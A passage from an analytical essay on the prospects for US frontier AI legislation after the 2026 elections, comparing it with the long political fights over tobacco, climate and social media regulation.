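Data center bills have the clearest public support. Chuck Schumer, who expects to become Senate majority leader, has said that protecting consumers from higher energy costs is one of his priorities. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, wants one "mega" bill on electricity costs, water use and secrecy, Broadband Breakfast reports. Such a law would help people who live near data centers, but it wouldn't require anyone to test an AI model. It might make rules for frontier AI less likely, because in Kingdon's account a policy window can close once officials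 feel they have dealt with the problem.

Democrats can also investigate without passing any law. In October, Zoe Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI had acted in ways its designers didn't intend. They couldn't compel answers because they were in the minority, but from January they can use committees to subpoena documents and make executives testify under oath. Testimony about a concealed accident could change more votes than another year of advocacy.

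### Republicans who favor rules

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have a bill to create a federal program that assesses and monitors advanced AI. In September they asked congressional leaders for a vote and argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas and the Democrat Ted Lieu want to require a "kill switch" that lets a person shut a system down. Obernolte sponsored the FRONTIER Act with Trahan in July. Russell Fry of South Carolina and a Democrat are founding a caucus that aims to start work on a federal framework and give small AI businesses a larger role in writing it.

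These Republicans agree that Congress should legislate, but they want different laws, so a bill that wins the support of one could lose another. Hawley distrusts the industry's own tests. Obernolte has sought a national rule to replace state laws, and Fry's caucus speaks for small companies that may want lighter requirements.

Solender notes that Congress has often worked across party lines after a crisis. After the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, it passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure and semiconductors and the first major gun safety law in decades. But the same president was willing to sign all of them.

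### The votes

WilmerHale's count, published on November 17, gave Democrats 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, which were 34 and 12 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Later results raised both totals. *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026) put the Democrats' final Senate total at 56, including independents who sit with them. *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years* (Commander, 2026) put their House total at 260 to the Republicans' 173 by December 4.

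| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed | Share of Republican members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 | 0% |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 | 17% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |

Two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on December 12. If Democrats won both, they would need 28 House Republicans for an override instead of 30. These totals assume that every member votes and no Democrat defects, although House Democrats disagreed in June about how far regulation should go. Absences would lower the number of votes needed.

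Winning over four Republican senators for a moderate bill is realistic, since Hawley is already willing to regulate and Senate Republican leaders spent the summer negotiating one. Winning over eleven to override a veto is much harder, because they would have to defy a president of their own party, and some who voted for the bill might still refuse to do that.

Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode him once, on the annual defense bill. He had vetoed it partly because it didn't repeal a law shielding online platforms from lawsuits. The House overrode the veto 322 to 87 and the Senate 81 to 13. Many Republicans voted to override because the bill funded the armed forces, not because they disagreed with him about the liability law.

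Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could likewise put AI rules into bills that Congress has to pass each year. The president can't veto a single section, so he would have to accept the AI rules or veto the whole bill. But he could object early, and Republican senators could then filibuster the bill until Democrats removed the rules. Mills thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect, and that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

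### What Trump might sign

Before the election, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. He has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. The main AI law he has asked for is a light national standard that overrides state laws. On the day of the accord, he also asked Congress to make "super intelligence" the official term for AI.

He has accepted some rules for technology companies, though. In May 2025 he signed the Take It Down Act, which requires online platforms to remove sexual images posted without a person's consent, including AI fakes. Congress passed it almost unanimously, and his wife supported it. The law doesn't regulate frontier developers, but his signing it suggests that he might sign a popular bill that he could present as his own.

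The accord could provide the basis for a law. Trump has already endorsed outside audits, and the text he signed allows for making them compulsory. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that the threat of a veto creates an opportunity for light-touch regulation. A law that copied the accord would improve on a promise because it would be enforceable. But companies would still choose their own auditors, and the government would have no new power to stop a dangerous release.

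Republicans would probably ask for something in return, most likely an override of state laws. Under the floor preemption that Trahan now plans, Illinois could keep its audits and California could add shutdown powers. Trump might refuse to sign a bill with the same federal duties unless it replaced those state laws. Supporters of regulation would then have to decide whether enforceable but modest duties nationwide were worth giving up stronger ones in a few large states.

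They are in a better position to refuse than they were in 2025. If Congress deadlocks, the state laws stay in force, and Democratic leaders can now keep a bill that overrides those laws from reaching a vote in either chamber until January 2029.

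## Tobacco: from medical evidence to federal regulation

The dispute over frontier AI regulation is only a few years old, too recent to show whether an industry can outlast public demand for rules. The dispute over tobacco regulation went on for decades. Researchers had good evidence by 1950 that smoking caused lung cancer, but no federal agency had general authority over cigarettes until 2009.

The 1950 studies in the United States and Britain found that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. The surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey had reported the same link in 1939, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*.

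| Year | Event | Years after the 1950 studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Tobacco companies publish the "Frank Statement" | 4 |
| 1964 | The US Surgeon General concludes that smoking causes lung cancer in men | 14 |
| 1965 | Congress requires a warning label on cigarette packs | 15 |
| 1970 | Congress bans cigarette advertising on television and radio | 20 |
| 1998 | The largest companies settle with 46 states | 48 |
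| 2000 | The Supreme Court rules that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no authority over tobacco | 50 |
| 2009 | Congress gives the FDA that authority | 59 |

Congress passed its first law on smoking and health only a year after the Surgeon General, the government's leading voice on public health, endorsed the science. It took another 44 years to give regulators power over tobacco products themselves.

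### Keeping doubt alive

In late 1953 the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies turned to John Hill, who ran a public relations firm. He persuaded them that funding science would serve them better than avoiding it. In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. It denied that anyone had proved cigarettes caused lung cancer and announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee to study the question.

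The committee didn't have to show that cigarettes were safe, because as long as research continued, the companies could tell smokers and legislators that the question was still open. Much of its money went to respectable scientists who studied other possible causes of cancer. Industry representatives also sat on a federal working group on smoking from 1968. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that they had used their seats to follow the government's work and try to influence it (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks 2009, *Compromise or Capitulation?*). She ruled that the companies had broken a federal racketeering law, and an appeals court agreed that they had knowingly deceived the public.

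The companies used the same method against research on secondhand smoke. In 1978 a polling firm told their lobbying group, the Tobacco Institute, that the nonsmokers' rights movement was "the most dangerous development" the industry had yet faced. The firm recommended finding medical evidence that other people's smoke was harmless. After the Environmental Protection Agency classified secondhand smoke as a cause of cancer in 1993, the industry paid scientists up to $10,000 to draft letters criticizing the decision. Most of the scientists didn't disclose the payment, according to the National Cancer Institute's *State and Local Legislative Action to Reduce Tobacco Use* (2000).

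Voluntary commitments also delayed regulation. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document written for a large British tobacco company. According to the document, companies knew their voluntary marketing codes didn't work, but promoted them to prevent mandatory rules and gain credibility with governments.

### The price of the warning label

In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule that would have required packs and advertisements to warn that smoking could kill. The tobacco companies took the matter to Congress, which replaced the rule in 1965 with a milder one. Early proposals had mentioned cancer, heart disease and death. After political pressure from the industry, the first label read "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health," according to *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention*.

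The 1965 law also stopped federal agencies, states and cities from requiring health warnings in cigarette advertising. That restriction was due to expire in mid-1969, so the companies had to bargain again. In 1970 Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio but broadened the preemption of state law and made it permanent. States could no longer impose any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising of correctly labeled cigarettes.

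City officials who wanted to restrict tobacco advertising to protect health therefore had to justify the restrictions on other grounds. In 1992 New York required one anti-smoking ad on city cabs for every four tobacco ads, and a court struck the rule down. Baltimore's limits on tobacco billboards survived in 1995, partly because the city said it wanted to prevent illegal sales to minors. Preston, Minnesota, lost a similar case after mentioning health risks.

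The labels also helped the companies argue in court that smokers knew the dangers. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the federal labeling law barred some claims that the companies should have given stronger warnings in their advertising, though smokers could still sue for fraud.

Glantz and colleagues consider the broadcast ban a mistake too. From 1967, stations that carried cigarette ads also had to carry free anti-smoking messages, which disappeared once the ads did. Cigarette consumption per adult fell while the messages ran and rose for about three years afterward. But the Federal Communications Commission had already proposed its own ban, which would also have ended the messages.

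The 1965 law's preemption clause covered advertising and labels, so states could still tax cigarettes, restrict sales and ban smoking indoors. They kept more power over tobacco than the 2025 moratorium would have left them over AI. Glantz, who has campaigned against the tobacco industry for decades, claims that the law protected it for half a century, which is too strong.

### State laws against local smoking bans

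The companies' lobbyists did well in Congress and state capitals but couldn't cover every city council. "We could never win at the local level," Victor Crawford, a former Tobacco Institute lobbyist, said in 1995. *The Tobacco Industry on Why it Needs Preemption* (2017), a collection of industry statements from the campaign group Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, includes his remark. In a 1994 Philip Morris document, Tina Walls compared the industry's opponents to Pac-Man, eating up one community at a time, and named statewide preemption as the solution.

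New Jersey passed the first preemptive state law in 1982, but it covered only smoking in health facilities and medical offices. Florida's 1985 law, which the industry supported, canceled existing local smoking rules and blocked new ones. By 1996, 31 states had preempted some kind of local tobacco rule, according to *Preemptive State Tobacco Control Laws* (1999), from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Many of these preemption clauses were in bills that seemed to restrict tobacco. In a 1991 memo, smokeless tobacco makers proposed a "Comprehensive Tobacco Control Act" that would resemble what health groups wanted and that the companies would appear to oppose.

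The industry did worse when it appealed directly to voters. In 1994 it spent at least $18.9 million on a California ballot measure that would have repealed every local tobacco ordinance in the state. Voters rejected it by more than two to one.

Campaigners found preemption hard to reverse. Delaware became the first state to repeal a ban on local smoking restrictions in 2002. Of 25 state laws that preempted local smoke-free rules, legislatures and courts had fully removed ten by about 2019, and repeal took 11 years on average, according to *Preemption in Tobacco Control*. That average probably understates the difficulty because it excludes laws that had not been repealed. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 states preempted local smoke-free workplace laws continuously from 1999 to 2021.

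The repeals also covered only smoking restrictions. From 2000 to 2010, the number of states preempting local smoking restrictions fell from 18 to 12, according to the CDC's *State Preemption of Local Tobacco Control Policies*. The number preempting local advertising rules stayed at 18, and the number preempting local rules on sales to minors rose from 21 to 22. By the time campaigners learned that they could win a repeal, local interest in regulating advertising and sales to minors had faded.

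It is harder to measure how many local laws preemption prevented. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) compared states at the end of 2001. States with preemption had an average of 35 local smoking ordinances and the others had 81, but the numbers varied so widely that the difference wasn't statistically significant. Smokers in states with preemption were also less likely to support smoke-free rules. Preemption may have reduced their support by preventing local debates, or it may have been easier to pass where smokers already disliked such rules.

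Chakraborty and colleagues partly avoided that problem by following the same states over time. While preemption was in force, about 0.37 fewer localities per state adopted smoke-free workplace laws each year, or roughly one fewer every three years. That average is modest, but some states changed much more. In Louisiana, no locality passed such a law under preemption during the study period, and 21 did after repeal. In Illinois, the number rose from 2 to 27.

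Colorado preempted local tobacco rules for decades until campaigners won repeal in 2019. Voters in the state then approved at least nine local tobacco taxes within about three years, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Better Tobacco Control Policy Starts Locally* (2022).

### Documents, lawsuits and the 1998 settlement

For decades smokers who sued the tobacco companies lost, as Viscusi and Hersch (2010) recount in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*. Juries tended to think that people who smoked had accepted the risk. In 1994 state attorneys general tried a different claim, seeking repayment of what their states had spent treating poor smokers through Medicaid. The companies couldn't argue that the states had accepted the risk of smoking, but the states still had to prove wrongdoing, and their prospects looked poor.

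Internal documents made that easier. The cigarette maker Brown & Williamson accused a paralegal of stealing confidential papers, some of which reached members of Congress. According to a later report by the Surgeon General, the papers showed that manufacturers knew cigarettes were addictive and caused cancer, and had concealed this for decades. Minnesota's lawsuit then made millions more pages public.

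In 1997 the tobacco companies agreed to a national deal under which they would accept FDA regulation in return for limits on lawsuits. The deal needed an act of Congress, and senators rewrote it into a tougher bill, which the companies spent heavily to defeat. In June 1998 the bill's supporters got 57 of the 60 votes they needed to end debate.

The states could settle without Congress, and that November 46 of them signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the largest companies. Together with four earlier state settlements, it committed the industry to pay about $250 billion over 25 years. By 2021, states had recovered more than $126 billion under the agreement, according to *Tobacco* (Hering, 2021), a chapter for the attorneys general's association. The agreement also banned most tobacco billboards and dissolved the Tobacco Institute and the research committee's successor.

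Smokers paid much of the cost of the settlement. Viscusi and Hersch describe the payments as largely equivalent to a cigarette tax, and the companies raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack within days. If a state had refused to sign, its smokers would still have paid more, but the state would have received none of the money. This helps explain why states as different as North Carolina and Massachusetts signed.

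The price rise probably did more for health than the advertising rules did. Economists commonly estimate that a 10 percent price rise cuts cigarette consumption by about 4 percent. A pack then cost a little over $2, so the 45-cent increase was about 20 percent, enough to cut consumption by about 8 percent. Despite the advertising rules, the industry's spending on advertising and promotion rose 22 percent in 1999, to $8.24 billion, according to *Reported awareness of tobacco advertising and promotion in China*.

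The settlement also gave the industry some structural power. Annual payments depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell, so a rapid fall in smoking leaves state budgets short of money.

### The FDA's two attempts

In 1996 the FDA declared that it could regulate cigarettes because nicotine was a drug. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2000, by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that if the FDA had authority over cigarettes, it would have to ban them because they were so dangerous. But Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965, all of which assumed that cigarettes would stay on sale. The Court therefore treated weak laws that the industry had accepted as evidence that Congress had never intended stronger regulation.

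The FDA then could not regulate cigarettes until Congress acted. Philip Morris, the market leader, came to support FDA regulation, which split the industry. The House passed a bill in July 2008 by 326 to 102, but President Bush threatened a veto and the Senate never voted on it. President Obama signed a very similar bill in June 2009. The president's position mattered a great deal, as it did in Baumgartner and colleagues' lobbying data.

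The 2009 law lets the FDA set standards for tobacco products, approve new products and reduce nicotine, but the agency cannot eliminate nicotine or ban cigarettes. The law also ended part of the 39-year-old federal preemption of state and local advertising rules. In exchange, states lost the power to set most of their own product standards.

Glantz and colleagues argue that the law's supporters settled for too little. The supporters had negotiated the main terms years earlier, when Republicans looked likely to stay in power, and didn't ask for more after the 2008 election. Philip Morris could also expect regulation to protect its lead, since new competing products needed FDA approval and those already on the market in early 2007 didn't. But the law had passed after more than a decade of failed attempts, and a tougher bill might have united the industry against it.

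Enforcement was slow as well. An appeals court struck down the FDA's first graphic warnings in 2012, and the agency chose not to appeal to the Supreme Court, according to *Call to Action*. The FDA issued new warnings in 2020, and the companies sued again.

### How much smoking fell without the FDA

About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, 24 percent in 1998, 21 percent in 2009 and 11 percent in 2023, according to federal surveys. The industry kept the FDA from regulating cigarettes for decades, until 2009, but the smoking rate had already halved by then, and most of that fall came before the 1998 settlement.

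Health information, taxes and local smoking rules all helped reduce smoking, and their effects are difficult to separate. In a 1993 document, Philip Morris predicted that smoking bans would cut consumption by three to five cigarettes per smoker per day and cost manufacturers more than $1 billion a year in profits. By 2001, 3,292 municipalities had some restriction on smoking, even though 18 states preempted local rules. No state had a comprehensive smoke-free law at the time, but 28 did in July 2026, according to the American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation (2026).

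Congress sometimes beat the industry too. It banned smoking on short domestic flights in 1988 and extended the ban to all flights to and from the United States by 2000, despite vehement industry opposition. Passengers and flight attendants who breathed other people's smoke had an obvious grievance, and the ban didn't require anyone to quit.

The political scientist Martha Derthick concludes in *Federalism and The Politics of Tobacco* that ordinary policymaking from 1964 to 1994 was "not ineffective in achieving control." The smoking figures support her, but about 46 million adults still smoked in 2009, and most of them had been children or not yet born when Congress settled for a warning label.

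## Fossil fuels: climate bills that came close and failed

In June 2009, four days after President Obama signed the tobacco law, the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions. The Senate never voted on it. Congress has come within a few votes of acting on climate change several times since 1988, but it has never set a national limit on carbon dioxide emissions.

| Measure | Closest it came | Outcome |
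|---|---|---|
| Bills after the 1988 hearings | No vote on binding limits | A 1992 treaty without binding targets |
| Energy tax, 1993 | House passed it 219–213 in a budget bill | Senators replaced it with a small fuel tax |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Senate voted 95–0 for conditions it didn't meet | No president asked the Senate to approve it |
| Waxman-Markey bill, 2009 | House passed it 219–212 | Senate leaders gave up in July 2010 |
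| Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | Senate passed it 51–50 | Became law, but Congress ended many of its subsidies in 2025 |

### The 1988 hearings and what Exxon knew

In June 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99 percent certain that the warming of recent decades was not natural. Senator Tim Wirth soon introduced a bill to cut carbon dioxide emissions by a fifth. George H. W. Bush, who was running for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect." Once elected, he insisted that a 1992 United Nations treaty contain no binding targets, and the Senate approved the treaty that October. The treaty let officials feel they had dealt with the problem, and the opportunity to pass climate policy ended.

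Exxon's scientists had been projecting global warming since the late 1970s. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, identifies 16 temperature projections from 1977 to 2003 in 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers. Company scientists produced 12 of these with their own models, mostly in collaboration with academics, and took the rest from other researchers.

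Ten of the 16 projections (63 percent) matched the temperatures that followed, within the margin of error. Some graphs contained several projections for different levels of emissions, and counting each graph or table once gives 10 matches out of 12, or 83 percent. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as in academic and government models. Supran and colleagues also scored the projections on a scale where 100 percent is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming no warming. The company's own models averaged 72 percent, while the three projections Hansen showed Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

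In 2000 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, nevertheless wrote that scientists didn't understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions." Two of the study's three authors have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies, but they used established statistical methods on public documents. Exxon had also published some of this research in journals, and Hansen had told Congress much the same thing. Legislators therefore had the information, and the doubts Exxon expressed in public probably did more to delay a law than anything it kept secret.

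In 1989 oil, coal and car companies and their trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition to oppose mandatory cuts in emissions. It lobbied Congress, sent representatives to UN negotiations and argued that the science was unsettled. In 1995 its technical advisers drafted a primer that called the potential effect of human emissions on the climate "well established." The draft also rebutted the main arguments of scientists who disagreed, but the coalition cut the rebuttal before distributing the primer.

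### The energy tax and the Kyoto vote

After the 1992 election, Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. In February 1993 President Clinton proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels, mainly to reduce the budget deficit. Because the tax was part of a budget bill, it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. But Democrats had an 11 to 9 majority on the Senate Finance Committee, so a single defector could stop it there. David Boren, a Democrat from the oil state of Oklahoma, refused to support the tax, and manufacturers and energy companies campaigned against it in other senators' states. The committee replaced the energy tax with a fuel tax increase of 4.3 cents a gallon. House Democrats had already voted for the unpopular energy tax, which never became law. They lost their majority in 1994, for many reasons, and later House Democrats remembered the episode when they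 considered the Waxman-Markey climate bill.

The next opportunity came when governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty with binding emissions targets for rich countries. In July 1997, five months before the talks ended, the Senate resolved 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign any agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The Global Climate Coalition and its allies spent about $13 million on advertising against the treaty that year.

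Opposition to climate policy was weaker than that vote suggests, just as opposition to preemption was weaker than the 99 to 1 vote on the AI moratorium suggests. Senators who favored a treaty, such as John Kerry, voted for the resolution because they also wanted China and India to take part. Labor unions opposed Kyoto too, because they feared factories would move abroad. A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, so Kyoto might have failed even without the coalition's opposition.

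President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001. In notes for a meeting with the Global Climate Coalition that June, the State Department wrote that he had done so partly because of the group's input, though this may have been flattery. BP, Shell and Ford had already left the coalition, and it disbanded in 2002.

### Waxman-Markey

Democrats again won the presidency and large majorities in Congress in 2008. The House bill that followed, named after its sponsors Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, would have set up a cap-and-trade system. The government would have issued a limited number of emission permits each year, which companies could buy and sell. Companies that could cut emissions cheaply would therefore have cut the most. Emissions would have fallen to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 percent below it by 2050. To win votes, the sponsors agreed to give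 away about 60 percent of the permits over the life of the program.

*Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets* (Meng, 2014) traces how the bill's prospects then changed. They improved in November 2009, when the Republican senator Lindsey Graham joined the effort to write a Senate version. They worsened in December, when countries failed to agree on a binding treaty in Copenhagen, and again in January 2010, when the Republican Scott Brown won a Senate seat in Massachusetts. Graham withdrew his support in April, and Senate leaders dropped the bill on July 22.

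Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14 percent of all federal lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010, according to Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy*. Not all of them opposed it. General Electric, which made wind turbines, and the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric were among the biggest spenders and stood to gain. Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford expected to lose, according to Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* reports that the expected winners outspent the expected losers overall.

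### How much lobbying hurt the bill

In 2019 the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode published an estimate of what all this lobbying did. They first had to work out how much each company would gain or lose, without relying on what it said in public. For this they used Intrade, a betting site that sold a contract on whether Congress would create a cap-and-trade system by the end of 2010. If a contract that would pay $1 sold for 40 cents, bettors put the chance at about 40 percent. Whenever that price moved, they could check what happened to a company's shares:

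share return = effect of the bill × change in its probability + ordinary market movements

Suppose the bill's chance of passing rose by 10 percentage points and a company's shares fell 0.3 percent more than the rest of the market would explain. Investors would then expect the bill's passage to cut the company's value by 3 percent, or $1.5 billion for a company worth $50 billion.

Meng and Rode then compared these gains and losses with lobbying records and found that companies with more at stake spent more. Using a model in which each company lobbies to raise its own expected value, they concluded that the losers' lobbying was more effective than the winners'. In total, lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing from 55 to 42 percent, according to *Climate Undermined by Lobbying* (Fernandez, 2019).

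Earlier research had estimated that the bill would have prevented $467 billion in climate damage worldwide. Meng and Rode put the expected cost of the lobbying at 13 percent of that, or about $60 billion. Much of the damage would fall on people in other countries, who can't vote in American elections, so preventing it is an extreme case of the diffuse benefits that Olson described.

A fall in the bill's chance of passing from 55 to 42 percent also means that it might well have failed without any lobbying. Of 100 such bills, 45 would fail without lobbying and 58 with it, so lobbying would be responsible for 13 of the 58 failures, or 22 percent.

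The estimate assumes that the betting price reflected what investors believed, but only 143 people traded the contract, for a total of $190,000, and two of them accounted for much of the volume. It also assumes that changes in the bill's chances did not coincide with other news that moved the same shares. Meng tested the method in several ways. One test used the bill's promise of free permits to manufacturers that used a lot of energy. When the bill's chances rose, companies just above the cutoff for these permits gained value relative to those just below it, which suggests that investors were following the details.

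The most doubtful assumption is that the losers lobbied more effectively than the winners. The winners spent more, so lobbying could have hurt the bill only if the losers got more for their money, and emLab, Meng's research group, confirms that the 13-point estimate follows from this difference. Yet Meng's 2014 working paper, which used the same betting market, found equal returns to lobbying for winners and losers. The later result may well be better, but the 13-point estimate shouldn't be quoted as a measurement when it depends on such a contested finding. Meng and Rode also couldn't establish why losers would lobby more effectively. They suggest that losers may organize better, know more about a policy's consequences or be able to trade favors on related issues.

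They propose giving more free permits to the companies most opposed to a bill. This would make the bill more likely to pass, but the government would give up revenue to buy polluters' support. Congress had an easier time regulating hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that are powerful greenhouse gases, and ordered an 85 percent cut in December 2020. American chemical companies made the substitutes and lobbied for the law, and President Trump signed it.

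### Small effects and large returns

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied lobbying on 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008, 45 of which became law. Each policy was a part of a bill that dealt with one issue, such as a tax credit for solar power. Kang followed policies from one bill to another, which matters because the solar credit failed in an energy bill and then passed in the law that rescued the banks.

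Lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing by an average of only 0.05 percentage points. Even $3 million spent against a policy that nobody else lobbied on would lower its chance by at most about 1.2 points. But the companies that lobbied earned average returns of 137 to 152 percent, because the policies were worth so much to them. For example, changing the chance that an $800 million policy passes by 0.09 points is worth $720,000, and the coal lobby spent only about $290,000 on each policy it lobbied on.

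In Kang's main model, opponents were also far more effective than supporters, but that difference can disappear when the model uses a different formula for how spending affects a policy's chances. This result is therefore weak support for Meng and Rode's finding.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Kang's average covers hundreds of provisions that few voters had heard of, while Meng and Rode studied one bill on which companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars. If one coalition had spent $350 million against Waxman-Markey and another had spent the same amount for it, Kang's formula would give a net effect of 2 to 3 points. Dividing the money among more coalitions would raise that figure. These sums are far larger than any in Kang's data, so the comparison is rough.

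Kang took the list of policies as given, so the study can't measure how often lobbying kept an idea from becoming a bill. Of the 493 policies that failed, only two became law in the next four years. Both aimed to prevent oil spills, and Congress passed them after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010. However, Kang matched proposals largely by their wording, so a thoroughly rewritten one could count as new.

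### Other explanations for 2010

The recession made any increase in energy prices hard to defend. Unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that Waxman-Markey would cost the average household only about $175 in 2020, but opponents called the bill a national energy tax. According to Pew, the share of Americans who said there was solid evidence of global warming fell from 71 percent in April 2008 to 57 percent in October 2009. The political scientists Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal later attributed most of the decline in concern to economic insecurity.

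The Senate's rules were another obstacle. In April 2009 senators voted 67 to 31 against using the budget process for cap-and-trade, so the bill needed 60 votes. Democrats and their allies held 60 seats for only about six months, and several of those senators came from states that depended on coal or heavy industry.

Health care reform passed the same Senate under the same 60-vote rule and during the same recession, so neither the rule nor the recession fully explains why the climate bill failed. Obama made health care his priority, and Democrats used their 60 votes to pass it in December 2009, but they no longer had 60 when the climate bill's turn came.

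The political scientist Theda Skocpol argued in a 2013 report that the bill also lacked grassroots support. Environmental groups had spent years negotiating with large companies and expected the resulting deal to win Republican votes. Few voters understood cap-and-trade or would have punished a senator for opposing it. The conservative Tea Party movement, by contrast, threatened Republicans with primary challenges. John McCain, who had sponsored cap-and-trade bills himself, faced such a challenge in 2010 and did not support this bill.

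Skocpol's explanation is persuasive about Republicans, but 44 House Democrats also voted against the bill, many from places where energy companies were major employers. Lobbying is also hard to separate from grassroots opposition, because industry donors helped fund some of the groups that organized it. The *Citizens United* decision of January 2010 let those donors spend more freely on elections.

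The Deepwater Horizon disaster, which helped pass the spill rules, may have hurt the climate bill. The bill's Senate sponsors had offered more offshore drilling to attract Republicans, and after the explosion many Democrats could no longer accept that.

### The 2022 law and its repeal

After passing Waxman-Markey, the House did not pass another major climate bill for twelve years. By then solar power was far cheaper, and Democrats again controlled Congress and the presidency, though with only 50 senators and the vice president's deciding vote. They used the budget process, which requires only a simple majority, so they needed every Democratic senator. Joe Manchin of West Virginia, whose family owned a coal business, made them drop a plan to penalize utilities that were slow to adopt clean power. He rejected the bill in December 2021 but agreed to a smaller version the following July.

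That version, the Inflation Reduction Act, provided about $370 billion over ten years, mostly in subsidies for clean energy. It set no limit on carbon dioxide, and its main penalty was a fee on methane leaks from oil and gas operations. Supporters expected factories and jobs to protect the law, since most of the new investment went to Republican districts.

In 2025, 21 House Republicans asked their leaders to preserve the energy tax credits. Nearly all of them then voted for the One Big Beautiful Bill, the tax package from which the Senate had removed the AI moratorium. The bill ended the credits for electric cars that September, phased out those for wind and solar power early and delayed the methane fee until 2034. Nuclear power and carbon capture, which have more Republican supporters, kept their credits. The Senate passed the bill 51 to 50, the same margin by which it had passed the original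 law. Democrats had used the budget process to enact the subsidies without Republican votes, and the same process let Republicans cut them on their own.

Congress had never limited carbon dioxide, so presidents used the Clean Air Act of 1970 to do it. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which allowed it to regulate emissions from cars. On February 12, 2026, the agency rescinded that finding and repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests*). In September it partly repealed carbon limits for power plants. Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* reports that the latest repeal lays the legal groundwork for the agency to abandon climate regulation completely.

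Massachusetts, California and others have sued over the vehicle decision, and the case was still pending on November 19 (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*). The Supreme Court is also considering whether federal law bars Colorado communities from seeking compensation for climate damage under state law. The EPA's retreat could weaken the oil companies' defense in such cases. In 2011 the Court blocked a federal lawsuit over power plant emissions because Congress had given the EPA the job of regulating them.

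## Social media: high public concern and little federal law

Meta and Google spent years arguing with legislators about social media before they argued about frontier AI. Most Americans wanted stricter rules. Two Pew surveys in 2023 found that 81 percent favored requiring parents' consent before minors could open a social media account, and 72 percent wanted more regulation of what companies do with personal data. Yet Congress has never passed a general privacy law, and the main federal law on children's privacy online dates from 1998, six years before Facebook existed.

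### Section 230

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post about a brokerage firm. Prodigy screened messages for offensive content, so the court treated it like a newspaper, which is responsible for what it prints. In 1991 another court had dismissed a similar case against CompuServe, a rival that didn't screen. A company could therefore protect itself from lawsuits by not moderating at all.

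Two members of Congress, the Republican Chris Cox and the Democrat Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 to remove that incentive. Under it, an online service is not legally the "publisher or speaker" of what its users post. Someone defamed on Facebook can sue the author but usually not Facebook. The section also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Its protections don't cover federal crimes, copyright violations or content that the service itself creates. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that AOL was immune even though the victim of false posts had reported them to the company, and most other courts followed.

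Few businesses depended on this immunity in 1996. Since then, companies have built services with billions of users, where nobody could check every post in advance. Wikipedia, review sites and newspapers with comment sections also need the immunity, and small sites would find it harder than Meta to afford lawyers and moderators. Repeal would therefore hurt many organizations that the public likes.

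Members of both parties criticize Section 230 but want opposite changes. Many Democrats want platforms to remove more harmful material, while many Republicans think platforms already remove too much.

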